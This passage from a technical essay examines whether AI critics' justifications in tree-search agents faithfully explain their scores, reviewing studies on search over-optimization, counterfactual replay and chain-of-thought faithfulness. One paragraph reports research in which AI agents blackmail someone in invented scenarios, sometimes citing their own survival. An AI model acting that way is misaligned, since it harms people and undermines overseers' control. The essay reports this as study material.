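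The models in that study are now far out of date, but later work has found the same dependence on the evaluator. Much of it uses process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of a solution. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares guided search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently. In one setting, guided search was over 20% ahead with a sample size of 1 and about 5% behind with a sample size of 32. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, found that no form of tree search beat generating eight solutions and keeping the one with the best final score. Tree search depends heavily on early scores, but the correlation between scores and correctness was only 0.37 ten steps before the point near the end of a solution where it reached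 about 0.5.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explain why more searching can make results worse. Each score is the step's true value plus some error, and a search that always takes the highest score favours steps with errors that raise their scores. In an invented example, one promising step has a true value of 0.7, each dead end has a true value of 0.4, and the critic's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.15. The critic gives the highest score to a dead end about 8% of the time when there is one dead end, and about 45% of the time when there are 20.

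The winning plan is more likely than the others to have an inflated score, and a justification for an inflated score will probably describe merits that the plan lacks. The search therefore, in effect, selects for such justifications, and readers may find them just as convincing as justifications for deserved scores.

Averaging repeated scores reduces random errors but doesn't remove systematic ones. Qian and colleagues tested this on routing problems, where the aim is to find the shortest tour of 50 points. They averaged 16 scores for each candidate and looked at the choice points they call conflict frontiers. The best continuation ranked 5.11 on average, and a search that kept the top four candidates would have discarded it at 64.4% of these frontiers.

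Systematic errors can make a critic's guidance worse than random choice. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, studied searches for the best machine-learning setup for a dataset. In each round, a language model read the results so far, wrote an assessment, and named the next setup to try. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the search ended with worse results than random choice on seven of eight datasets. Random errors that Du and colleagues injected deliberately did almost no harm, because the search keeps the best setup it has found and a random pick is as good as unguided exploration. Injected errors that consistently pointed towards bad setups were harmful. Stronger models mostly did less harm, and the harm from Llama 3.1 8B largely disappeared when the search had more setups to choose from and more rounds.

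In one of their runs, the model found a strong setup in the first round and praised it in every later round, yet kept proposing steadily worse alternatives. Someone who read only the written assessments would have expected it to try similar setups, so it is risky to infer the path from the text.

Better evaluators do help. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), checking each of an agent's steps raised its success rate on TauBench, a test of agents that use tools, from 48.7% with one candidate action per step to 55.7% with nine. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), search helps most when a reliable check, such as a set of software tests, can be run on the finished result. Gains of 10–40% are common in those cases, but they are usually marginal for open-ended tasks without a reliable check. SPIRAL has no such check while it searches, because its simulator makes up the tools'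 results.

None of these studies measures faithfulness. A critic with poor judgement, like the one that confused the two Northgates, can still explain its score accurately, and that score can still determine the path.

### Explanations computed from the search record

The search record is a better source than the critic's justifications for explaining why the search preferred one branch, because the algorithm used the numbers in that record. But a tree with hundreds of nodes is hard to read, so several systems translate the record into answers to questions. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) describes one for board games that builds "why" and "why not" explanations by comparing a move's statistics with those of its siblings.

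*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system for a planner that assigns vehicles to passengers' trip requests. When a user asks about a particular plan in ordinary language, one model call sorts the question into one of 26 types, and another translates it into a formal statement about the search tree. Ordinary code then checks the statement against the stored nodes, and a final model call puts the result into prose. Depending on the question, the check may use a single node, an average over many nodes, or a comparison of two branches in computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures.

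An and colleagues tested the system on 620 questions with known answers. On an automatic measure of factual consistency, its answers scored 72.12% with a GPT model and 67.88% with Llama 3.1. Without the logical machinery, GPT-4o scored 42.31% and Llama 3.1 scored 25.77%. Computing the evidence in code helps a great deal, but the factual consistency of the final prose is still far from perfect.

Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, dropped the formal logic and let a language model answer questions from the recorded search tree. Their agent crosses a slippery frozen lake on a grid, trying not to fall into holes. They wrote 21 test questions, and 15 of the model's answers passed every check for key facts, such as the agent's chosen action and the risks involved.

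Their sample answer shows that an explanation can be wrong even when the record it draws on is accurate. The agent had moved left, and the answer correctly gives left the highest average value, −0.733 over 363 visits. It then says that the agent rejected moving down because of a high risk rate of 34.1%. A few lines later it puts the risk of moving down at 78.4% and the risk of moving left at 58.4%. If the 34.1% figure were right, moving down would have been safer than moving left. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*. They gave language models measurements of how much each input had influenced a game-playing agent's decisions, and the explanations still frequently contained reasoning errors.

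When the tree contains too little evidence, Lu and colleagues' system runs new simulations from the relevant node and answers from those. This is useful for a question like "What would have happened if the agent had gone right?" but risky for "Why didn't the agent go right?", because simulations run after the decision can't have caused it. If the search hardly explored the right-hand branch, that is the true reason the agent didn't go right, even if later simulations show that going right was a bad idea.

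Both of these systems explain searches whose values come from simulated outcomes and known rewards, so an investigator can trace a value back to an event such as a fall through the ice. For a search agent like SPIRAL, the record can show that one branch had a higher average than another and which critic scores went into each average, but an investigator can't trace the values back any further than those scores.

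### Replaying the search with one score changed

An investigator can also use the search record to test whether a particular score mattered. They change that score in the stored tree, recalculate the rewards and averages, and apply the final rule again. If the chosen plan changes, the score mattered. This is the kind of intervention described earlier, applied to the score instead of the plan. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) uses a related method for robots that follow an explicit tree of rules. It explains why a robot did one thing and not another by searching for changes to the robot's variables that would have led to the alternative.

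Suppose that in the migraine example the planner did propose attending the meeting. Once the meeting is organised, the search visits "attend" twice and "record" three times. All the actions are valid, so each reward is 0.5 plus half the critic's score. The critic gave "attend" a score of 0.3, which makes its first reward 0.65 (all the numbers are invented):

| Next action | Rewards | Average | Average if the critic had given "attend" 1.0 |
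|---|---|---|---|
| Attend | 0.65, 0.90 | 0.775 | 0.95 |
| Record | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the critic's original score of 0.3, the agent records without attending. When the replay changes the score to 1.0, "attend" has the higher average and the plan includes the unnecessary call. Any score below 0.8 would have led to the original plan, so a reader doesn't need to know why the critic wrote 0.3 instead of 0.5.

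The arithmetic is exact for this set of nodes, but a different score might have led the search to different nodes. In the original run, the search tried each action once. When it chose its third visit, the parent node had three visits, and UCT favoured "record" by 2.52 to 2.22. With a score of 1.0 for "attend", UCT would have favoured "attend" by 2.57 to 2.52. The third and fourth visits could still reuse stored nodes, in a different order, if the planner made the same proposals. But the fifth visit would go to a new step on the "attend" branch, for which there is no stored node.

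So the altered search would end with "record" averaging 0.925 over two visits, and with three rewards for "attend": 1.00, 0.90 and one unknown. "Attend" would win only if the unknown reward was above 0.875. The replay on the fixed tree settled only the narrower question of whether the final rule would have picked another plan from these same nodes.

To answer the wider question, the investigator has to restart the search at the point where it diverges and call the models again. Because the planner is random, a second run might produce a different plan even with the original score. The investigator therefore needs several runs with the original score and several with the changed one, to compare how often each plan appears. This takes much more computation than recalculating a table, and the result is a difference in frequency, not a definite answer about the original run.

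Changing one score at a time can also miss causes, as it did for the plan with two flaws. If the second reward for "attend" had also been 0.65, raising either of the branch's two critic scores to 1.0 would bring its average only to 0.825, below the 0.90 for "record". Raising both would bring the average to 1.00 and change the plan.

Even a perfect replay can't show why the critic gave a score, because the replay starts from that score. The critic may have given "attend" a low score because the call was redundant, which might be the reason in its written justification, or because of an odd word in the tool's description. In both cases the recorded score is 0.3 and the replay gives the same result. To tell the two apart, the investigator has to change the plan or the description and run the critic again.

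## Can a justification written after the score be a true report of it?

SPIRAL's critic prints its score before its justification, which suggests a quick argument that the justification can't be faithful:

1. A language model writes from left to right, so later tokens can't affect earlier ones.
2. The critic writes the justification after the score.
3. So the justification did not cause the score.
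4. So the justification is unfaithful.

Steps 1 to 3 are correct for SPIRAL, but step 4 doesn't follow from them. Suppose a football referee blows the whistle and then says "handball". The word came too late to cause the whistle, but it is still the right explanation if the referee blew because of a handball. It would be wrong if the referee saw nothing and was reacting to the crowd's shouting.

Step 4 wrongly treats a sentence and the reason it states as the same thing. The sentence "the plan names the right bank" was written after the score, so it can't have raised the score. But the bank's name was in the critic's input from the start, so the name could have raised it. A faithful justification has to report the cause correctly, but it doesn't have to be a cause itself. Barez and colleagues require that changing a stated step can change the answer. That requirement therefore suits reasoning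 that comes before an answer, but a justification written after the score would always fail it, however accurate.

An accurate report is at least possible. As a model reads a plan, it computes internal numbers, called hidden states, at each token, and it can use them when writing any later token. The hidden states behind a score of 0.9 are therefore still available when the critic writes its justification. Hidden states can also contain much of the information needed for a score before the model writes anything. In *BoRP*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple regression to predict a user-satisfaction score for a chatbot conversation from the hidden states of the model Qwen3-14B. The regression's scores agreed with those of human experts at 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When Qwen3-14B wrote its scores out, the best result was 0.62.

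This shows that information about a judgement can be present, but not that a written justification uses it. With the 0.9 already in its input, the critic could write the kind of reason people give for a high score, whatever had produced this one. Using the information could produce the same sentence, so we can't tell which process took place by reading it.

### Predicting the critic's next score

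Counterfactual simulatability is a suitable test for reports. One reader sees the plan, the score and the justification, and predicts how the critic will score altered versions of the plan. A second reader makes the same predictions from the plan and score alone. If the justification is a good report of what the critic responds to, the first reader's predictions should be more accurate.

One of the requests that Zhang and colleagues gave SPIRAL was to transfer $1,000 to a friend's account at Chase bank. A model without search filled in the bank as "user's bank", while SPIRAL wrote "Chase bank". Suppose the critic gives SPIRAL's plan 0.9 and writes that it names the right bank. The two readers now predict whether each altered plan will score high or low (all the predictions and results are invented):

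| Change to the plan | Without the justification | With the justification | Critic's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chase bank" becomes "user's bank" | Low | Low | Low |
| $1,000 becomes $100 | Low | High | High |
| "Transfer" becomes "send" | High | High | High |
| "Chase bank" becomes "Chase" | High | High | Low |

The reader without the justification gets two out of four right, and the reader with it gets three. The extra correct answer is for the plan that sends $100. The justification mentions only the bank, and this critic does ignore the amount, whereas a reader relying on common sense would expect the plan to score badly. Both readers miss the last change because the critic requires the exact words "Chase bank", and the justification doesn't say that the wording matters.

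Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this comparison into a number, the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Here the gain is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, so the justification removed half of the errors. The gain can be negative. If the critic had given the $100 plan a low score, the reader without the justification would have been right three times and the reader with it only twice, for a gain of −1. The justification would still have described the plan accurately, but it would have misled its reader about the critic.

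The result depends on which alterations the investigator chooses. If they are too drastic, both readers will predict the score easily. If they bring in new facts, the test starts to measure what the reader believes about the critic's general knowledge. For example, replacing Chase with an obscure credit union tests whether the critic has heard of it.

Another language model could check the justification, but how well it does so may depend on the question it is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three models each rate 2,800 explanations of why a request had been denied, in cases with several grounds for denial. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, the models passed nearly every explanation, and their ratings barely tracked fidelity, scoring 0.54 to 0.56 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they were asked instead whether changing exactly the facts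 named would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. In the rent plan with the wrong bank and the wrong amount, a model asked only whether the reason is true could likewise pass "the plan names the wrong bank", although correcting the bank alone leaves the score at 0.2.

### What models' explanations reveal

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) ran the first test of this kind on free-text explanations from language models. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes-or-no questions that require several reasoning steps, and choose the better of two replies to an online post, which is close to a critic's job. For each explanation, language models wrote six to ten related questions. Human annotators, or GPT-4 for the choice between replies, then inferred from the explanation how the model that gave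 it would answer them. They set aside any question the explanation had no bearing on.

In one case, GPT-4 said that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork isn't commonly eaten in Morocco. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. These are the shares of inferences that matched the model's actual answers:

| Task | Model | Explanation first | Answer first |
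|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing a reply | GPT-3.5 | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| Choosing a reply | GPT-4 | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between explanations written before the answer and those written after it, although they had expected the earlier ones to be more revealing. This is direct evidence that coming second doesn't make an explanation worthless, but the models tested are now very old.

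They also made a model explain the answer it had not chosen. The model did so, and the share of correct inferences fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. So models can argue for an answer they didn't give, and the test detects it. A made-up reason for the answer the model did give is much harder to detect, because it at least points the reader toward that answer. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with the share of correct inferences.

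An accuracy of 84% isn't very informative without knowing how well readers would have done with no explanation. Mayne and colleagues (2026) included this baseline when they tested 18 models on seven datasets, with tasks such as predicting from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. The altered cases were other entries from the same dataset that differed in one or two features, and the readers were five language models. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the readers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. The normalised gain was positive for every model, from 11% to 37%. These figures cover both orders, because the experiment randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar comparison with human users as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

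But an explanation might help the reader without being a report of anything inside the model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a larger gain than the substitutes in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

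So a model with no access to the computation it was explaining could produce roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The explanations may still be true, because models with similar training may well diagnose heart disease by similar criteria, which an outsider could then describe correctly. Part of the gain may also have little to do with criteria, since almost any confident argument for the original answer might make a reader less likely to expect a change. In cases where the answer stayed the same, one of the readers, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% of the time with one.

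The remaining advantage of a few points is therefore the evidence that models report on themselves. Mayne and colleagues attribute it to privileged self-knowledge. They point out that the Gemma 3 models show the same advantage without reasoning privately before they answer, so it can't come only from access to a private reasoning text. But a model that gives cholesterol too much weight in its diagnoses may also do so when it writes about heart disease in general. Its explanation would then fit its own behaviour better than an outsider's would, even if it drew on nothing from the particular diagnosis. This possibility hardly matters for predicting a critic's next score, but it matters for whether the justification reports how the current score came about.

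Some explanations were also much worse than the averages suggest. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. Across all models, the gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on these dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions on the dilemmas worse, with a gain of −30.4%. A developer can't safely assume that any of these figures apply to a planning critic, and would have to measure the gain on the critic's own tasks.

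### Asking the model where its answer would change

Models do much worse when they have to specify exactly what would have changed their answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make a prediction and then revise the input to reverse that prediction. The researchers had already collected each model's prediction for every possible input (1,600 to 1,936 per dataset), so they knew the smallest change that would work.

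With no limit on the size of the change, the models nearly always succeeded, but their changes were often uninformative. When OpenAI's o3 had to alter a house so that o3 itself would value it above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of rooms and floors. When the prompt asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little. On a task about predicting people's incomes, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9% of the answers gave the smallest change that worked.

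The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote during the task. The model reasoned about the boundary of some external classifier, never about how it would itself respond to the revised input. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the researchers' explanation, that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation, is not specific to these models. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) likewise found that models' predictions often don't match their own accounts of what would change those predictions.

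The two sets of results are compatible, because knowing which features matter is easier than knowing where the threshold lies. A reader might correctly infer from a critic's justification that removing a redundant step would raise the score, but still have no help in guessing whether it would rise to 0.5 or 0.9. This is a serious limitation in a search, where the chosen plan can depend on which side of a threshold a score falls, as in the replay of the migraine example.

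Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, may improve such reports. The 2026 paper by Mayne and colleagues cites several projects in which it made models describe internal information more accurately. SPIRAL's critic is an ordinary prompted model with no fine-tuning, so the small advantage measured in explanations from models without this training is a better guide to its justifications.

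### Score first or reason first

Even if a justification can be accurate whether it comes before or after the score, the order can change the score itself. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, asked four GPT models to rate 25 sets of dialogues from 1 to 10, where 10 meant severe problems. One version of GPT-4 gave an average of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first. Its reasons were similar in both cases, so a reader could not have told from them alone which score they went with. A later version of GPT-4 scored almost the same either way (7.54 and 7.69). The experiment had no human ratings for comparison, so it shows that order can change scores but not which order is more accurate.

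Sun and colleagues did compare the orders with human judgement, using 700 conversations that experts had rated from 1 to 5. Except for the order of the output and the examples of it, their reason-first and score-first prompts were the same. The numbers are Krippendorff's alpha again:

| Model | Reason first | Score first | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 | 0.564 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
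| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.697 |

Writing the score first gave better agreement with the experts for all three models, though the difference was tiny for Qwen3-14B. These figures are baselines in a paper that promotes reading scores from hidden states, so the prompts may not have had much tuning. Sun and colleagues take Qwen3-Max's result as confirmation that stronger models benefit from explicit reasoning steps, but that can't be right if the model wrote its reasoning only after the score. Asking for a rationale might still have helped, because the prompt told the model to formulate one, base the score on it, and then print the score before the rationale. The lead over the score-only prompt is also small enough that it may be noise.

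*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports an effect in the same direction for another model, OLMo2-32B, whose scores agreed better with human annotations when they came before the explanation. Some evidence favours explanations, but it compares them with no explanation. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) reports that ChatGPT's ratings matched human ratings better when it also had to explain them. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the explanation before the verdict generally made judges less consistent on an easy set of comparisons. On a hard set, weaker judges often got much worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

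Order can therefore change both the scores and their accuracy, and neither order is always better. A designer may have good reason to keep SPIRAL's score-first format if it makes the critic's scores more accurate, since accurate scores are more useful to the search. But in that format the justifications can only be reports of the score, and there is no good reason to trust them until someone has tested whether they are accurate.

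### Critics that reason before they print

The models that Zhang and colleagues used for SPIRAL, such as Llama 3.3, start writing their answer immediately. Many newer models write a long private reasoning trace before they reply. If a developer put such a model into SPIRAL without other changes, its one-line reply would still begin with the score, but the model might have written "the bank is right" in its trace before it settled on a number. Step 2 of the argument would then be true only of the printed line, and the considerations in the justification could have helped cause the score.

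The printed justification might summarise the trace or depart from it. Suppose the trace includes the observations that the bank is right but the plan sends $100 instead of $1,000, and ends with a score of 0.6. "Right bank, but too little money" would be a fair summary. "The plan lacks a confirmation step" would be a departure, which a developer who kept the trace could catch by comparing the two texts. "The plan names the right bank" is harder to classify, because it is in the trace but omits the reason for the lower score.

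A shorter text can be as good a report as a longer one. Mayne and colleagues had full traces for the Qwen 3 models, and found that the models' explanations helped readers predict behaviour more than the traces did, even though the explanations averaged 135 words and the traces 722. Readers may have struggled to find what mattered in the traces, and only the explanations were written in response to a request to say what mattered.

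More private reasoning does not seem to make the printed explanations much more faithful. When Mayne and colleagues increased the amount of reasoning, the gain from Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations rose slightly and the gain from GPT-5.2's did not change. More reasoning may not improve the verdicts much either, at least on easy tasks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten reasoning models marked answers to difficult questions after being given the correct answers. Lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low affected neither their accuracy nor their leniency. If a judge reaches the same verdicts with less reasoning, some of a longer trace may have no influence on the verdict. A justification that faithfully summarised such a trace could therefore still be wrong about what produced the score.

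## Does reasoning written before the score produce it?

Researchers test whether a reasoning trace influences an answer by editing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. The same tests would work on the critics in Tree of Thoughts and LATS, which reason in writing before they score, and on any reasoning model used as a critic. They would reveal nothing about SPIRAL's justifications, which come after the score.

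A plan can affect the score by two routes:

plan → reasoning → score

plan → score

The plan can affect the score by two routes, and a score can depend on both. In a mediated effect, the plan changes the score through the reasoning: the critic reads the plan and writes "the bank is right", and this sentence raises the score. The plan can also have a direct effect, because it is still in the model's input when the model writes the score. The bank's name can then raise the score whatever the critic wrote in its reasoning.

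A transplant can separate them. Suppose the critic reasons about the rent plan with the right bank and again with the wrong bank, and an investigator then swaps the two pieces of reasoning before the critic scores (all the scores are invented):

| | Reasoning from the right-bank plan | Reasoning from the wrong-bank plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with the right bank | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Plan with the wrong bank | 0.7 | 0.3 |

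Changing the bank and letting the reasoning change with it lowers the score by 0.6. Changing the bank while keeping the reasoning fixed lowers it by 0.2, which is the direct effect. Changing only the reasoning lowers it by 0.4, which is the mediated effect. These two effects don't always add up to the total. If a good plan or good reasoning were enough for 0.9 on its own, three of the four cells would contain 0.9. An investigator who started with the good plan and changed only the plan or only the reasoning would then find no effect, as with the plan that had two flaws.

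### Four ways to edit the reasoning

Most of these tests go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took a 175-billion-parameter model, had it reason for a few sentences about multiple-choice questions from eight collections, and then altered the reasoning in four ways:

- They cut it short after each sentence and asked for the answer.
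- They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model write the rest.
- They had a model reword the beginning without seeing the question, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information.
- They replaced all of it with rows of dots, in case the model only needed the extra computation that comes with a longer text.

In one question, 30% of people in an invented country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%, even though 7.2% was closer.

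The first two columns of figures below are, roughly, the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers made the edit:

| Questions | Cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 points |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 points |
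| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

On the logic questions, reasoning changed many answers but improved accuracy only slightly. Rewording the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, and writing dots instead of reasoning brought no gain. On seven of the eight collections, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, which suggests that more capable models depended less on the reasoning.

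Lanham and colleagues limited their claims because they could not independently observe the model's real process, and each test could rule out only one way the reasoning might be unfaithful. Later researchers have refined the edits. Zaman and Srivastava, for example, replace the reasoning with a single ellipsis because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. But researchers have made larger changes to how they interpret an answer that stays the same after an edit.

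### When a planted error changes nothing

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by reversing the logic of its first reasoning step and letting it rewrite all the later steps. A second model then rated how similar the new answer was to the original. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but in only 20% of mathematics cases. In one case, the altered first step denied that humans cause global warming, yet the agent gave nearly the same answer as before. Khanzadeh concludes that reasoning about factual matters is largely a performance.

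It is unclear how many cases these rates cover. The paper mentions 500 queries but discusses 30 audited traces, with an overall rate of 76.7%, which would be 23 out of 30. The three subject rates can't all come from those 30 traces, because 96% needs at least 23 science cases and 92% needs at least 12 general-knowledge cases, for a total of at least 35.

A more basic objection is that the agent may have corrected the planted error. Khanzadeh reports that it often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual conclusion. If it wrote "but the evidence points to human activity", that sentence may have produced the final answer. The edit would then show only that the answer didn't depend on the original first step, since it could still have depended on the later reasoning.

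To see how this would look in a critic, suppose that an investigator changes "the bank is right" to "the bank is wrong" in its reasoning about a good plan. The original score was 0.9 (the results are again invented):

| What the critic does | Score if it must answer at once | Score after it continues | What it writes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the error | 0.9 | 0.9 | Nothing about the bank |
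| Corrects the error | 0.3 | 0.9 | "Wait, Northgate is the right bank" |
| Follows the error | 0.3 | 0.3 | "So the landlord won't get the money" |

In the second row, the written text affects the score twice, because the error lowers it and the correction restores it. If an experiment records only the score after the critic continues, this case looks the same as the first row. Asking for the score immediately helps, but a critic could also compare the false sentence with the plan and discount it without writing anything. It would then still give 0.9, just as a critic that ignores its reasoning would.

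Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to sort out these cases. They corrupted one step of a model's reasoning, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. In 21,238 continuations by Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, the answer became wrong 27.8% of the time. A judge model classified another 45.3% as silently ignoring the error and 26.9% as openly correcting it. The split between silent and open recovery is unreliable. With four different instructions to the judge, the share of recovered answers classified as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators also found fewer open corrections than the original labels had.

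The share of wrong answers is more reliable, and it depended heavily on problem difficulty. Numerical errors led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics problems, but 64.5% of the time on a harder set of multistep arithmetic. On the easier problems, the model could work out the answer again from the question, whether or not it mentioned the error. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model had another way to reach it, but not that the model used that way before anyone tampered with its reasoning.

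Training a model to check its work makes the test harder to interpret. Jia and Mu also tested a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Planted errors led the small model to a wrong answer in only 2.7% to 16.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. A critic that checks its reasoning well would undo most of the investigator's edits, so it could appear to ignore its reasoning.

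Silent repair may be less common when models make the errors themselves than when researchers plant them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for silent corrections of models' own errors and found none except where the model had probably seen the question in training. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained an error but reached the correct answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory passage or the model openly repaired it. In another 14, the error concerned a side point or was too small to affect the conclusion. Only the remaining two lacked a valid argument for their answer. An investigator who plants an error therefore also needs to check that it should change the score if it were true.

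### Text the model might have written itself

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that handwritten edits often understate the influence of reasoning, because they don't fit the surrounding text and the model ignores or overwrites them. They instead resample many continuations from a chosen point and compare the outcomes of those that contain a given idea with the outcomes of those that don't.

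In tests on invented scenarios where an AI agent can blackmail someone, handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern changed the blackmail rate little on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced itself at the same point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

Resampling can also show that a stated motive had little effect on a decision. The models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first, but these sentences were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed the decision to blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect. Macar and colleagues had to remove each idea repeatedly to measure this, because models often restate a deleted idea a few lines later.

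In another experiment by Macar and colleagues, Qwen3-8B did a task close to a critic's job: it read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate for an IT post. They measured how much the chance of "yes" changed after the model wrote each kind of sentence. Remarks that the candidate's earlier role was more senior made "no" more likely. The equivalent for a critic would be the change in its average score after it writes that a step is redundant.

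### Early decisions that text can still reverse

Stopping a model at many points in its reasoning shows what it would do if it had to decide at each point. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The agent moved through a 9-by-9 text grid, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each turn it saw the whole grid, reasoned, and moved up, down, left or right. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per turn and recorded the probability of each move.

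The researchers define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes. Across 1,276 decisions, commitment came a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 of these decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence that announced the final move. The preference had settled before that sentence in all but one case (99.87%), by a median of 523 tokens.

Other results from the same study make it unlikely that the agent generally decided first and invented its reasons afterwards, as this finding might suggest. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. The first mention of a possible move came a median of 30% of the way through the text, and only 37% of decisions settled before that mention. Announcements also tend to come late because a sentence that names the winning move doesn't count as one if a later sentence mentions a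 different move.

Okcu and colleagues then combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move, in 396 pairs. Whether they used the first 10%, 50% or 90% of that reasoning, the move it had originally led to got an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, while the move originally chosen for the grid got 0.13 to 0.17.

Inserting one sentence could change the agent's preferred move. At points where the agent's second-favourite move wasn't the one it finally made, the researchers inserted a claim that the second-favourite was correct. The agent always switched when its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference in 9.6% of cases.

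An agent can settle on a move early and still change it when different reasoning is transplanted in. Once the agent had settled, the rest of its own reasoning usually agreed with the move and so left it unchanged, while the transplants show what different text would have done. Suppose that a critic writes ten sentences and would give 0.9 if stopped at any point after the fifth. Its eighth sentence, "so the bank is right", had no effect on the score, but "wait, this is the wrong bank" in its place might have lowered the score to 0.3. The score may also still have come from the reasoning, since the first five sentences may have produced it.

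The "belief-action gap" in the title is a separate measurement. Okcu and colleagues trained classifiers to read the agent's position, and whether it had the key, from the model's hidden states. They also estimated from its moves how much it valued each position. The gap is the value the agent gave up by moving as it did:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Both averages are over the positions that the classifiers consider possible. In the study's example, the best move is worth 3.95 and the chosen move 2.47, so the gap is 1.48. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. But the classifiers identified the exact position in 13.1% of cases after reasoning, down from 34.8% before. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the agent act on information it already had, rather than giving it more accurate information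 about the grid. This is the study's least secure result, because the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing.

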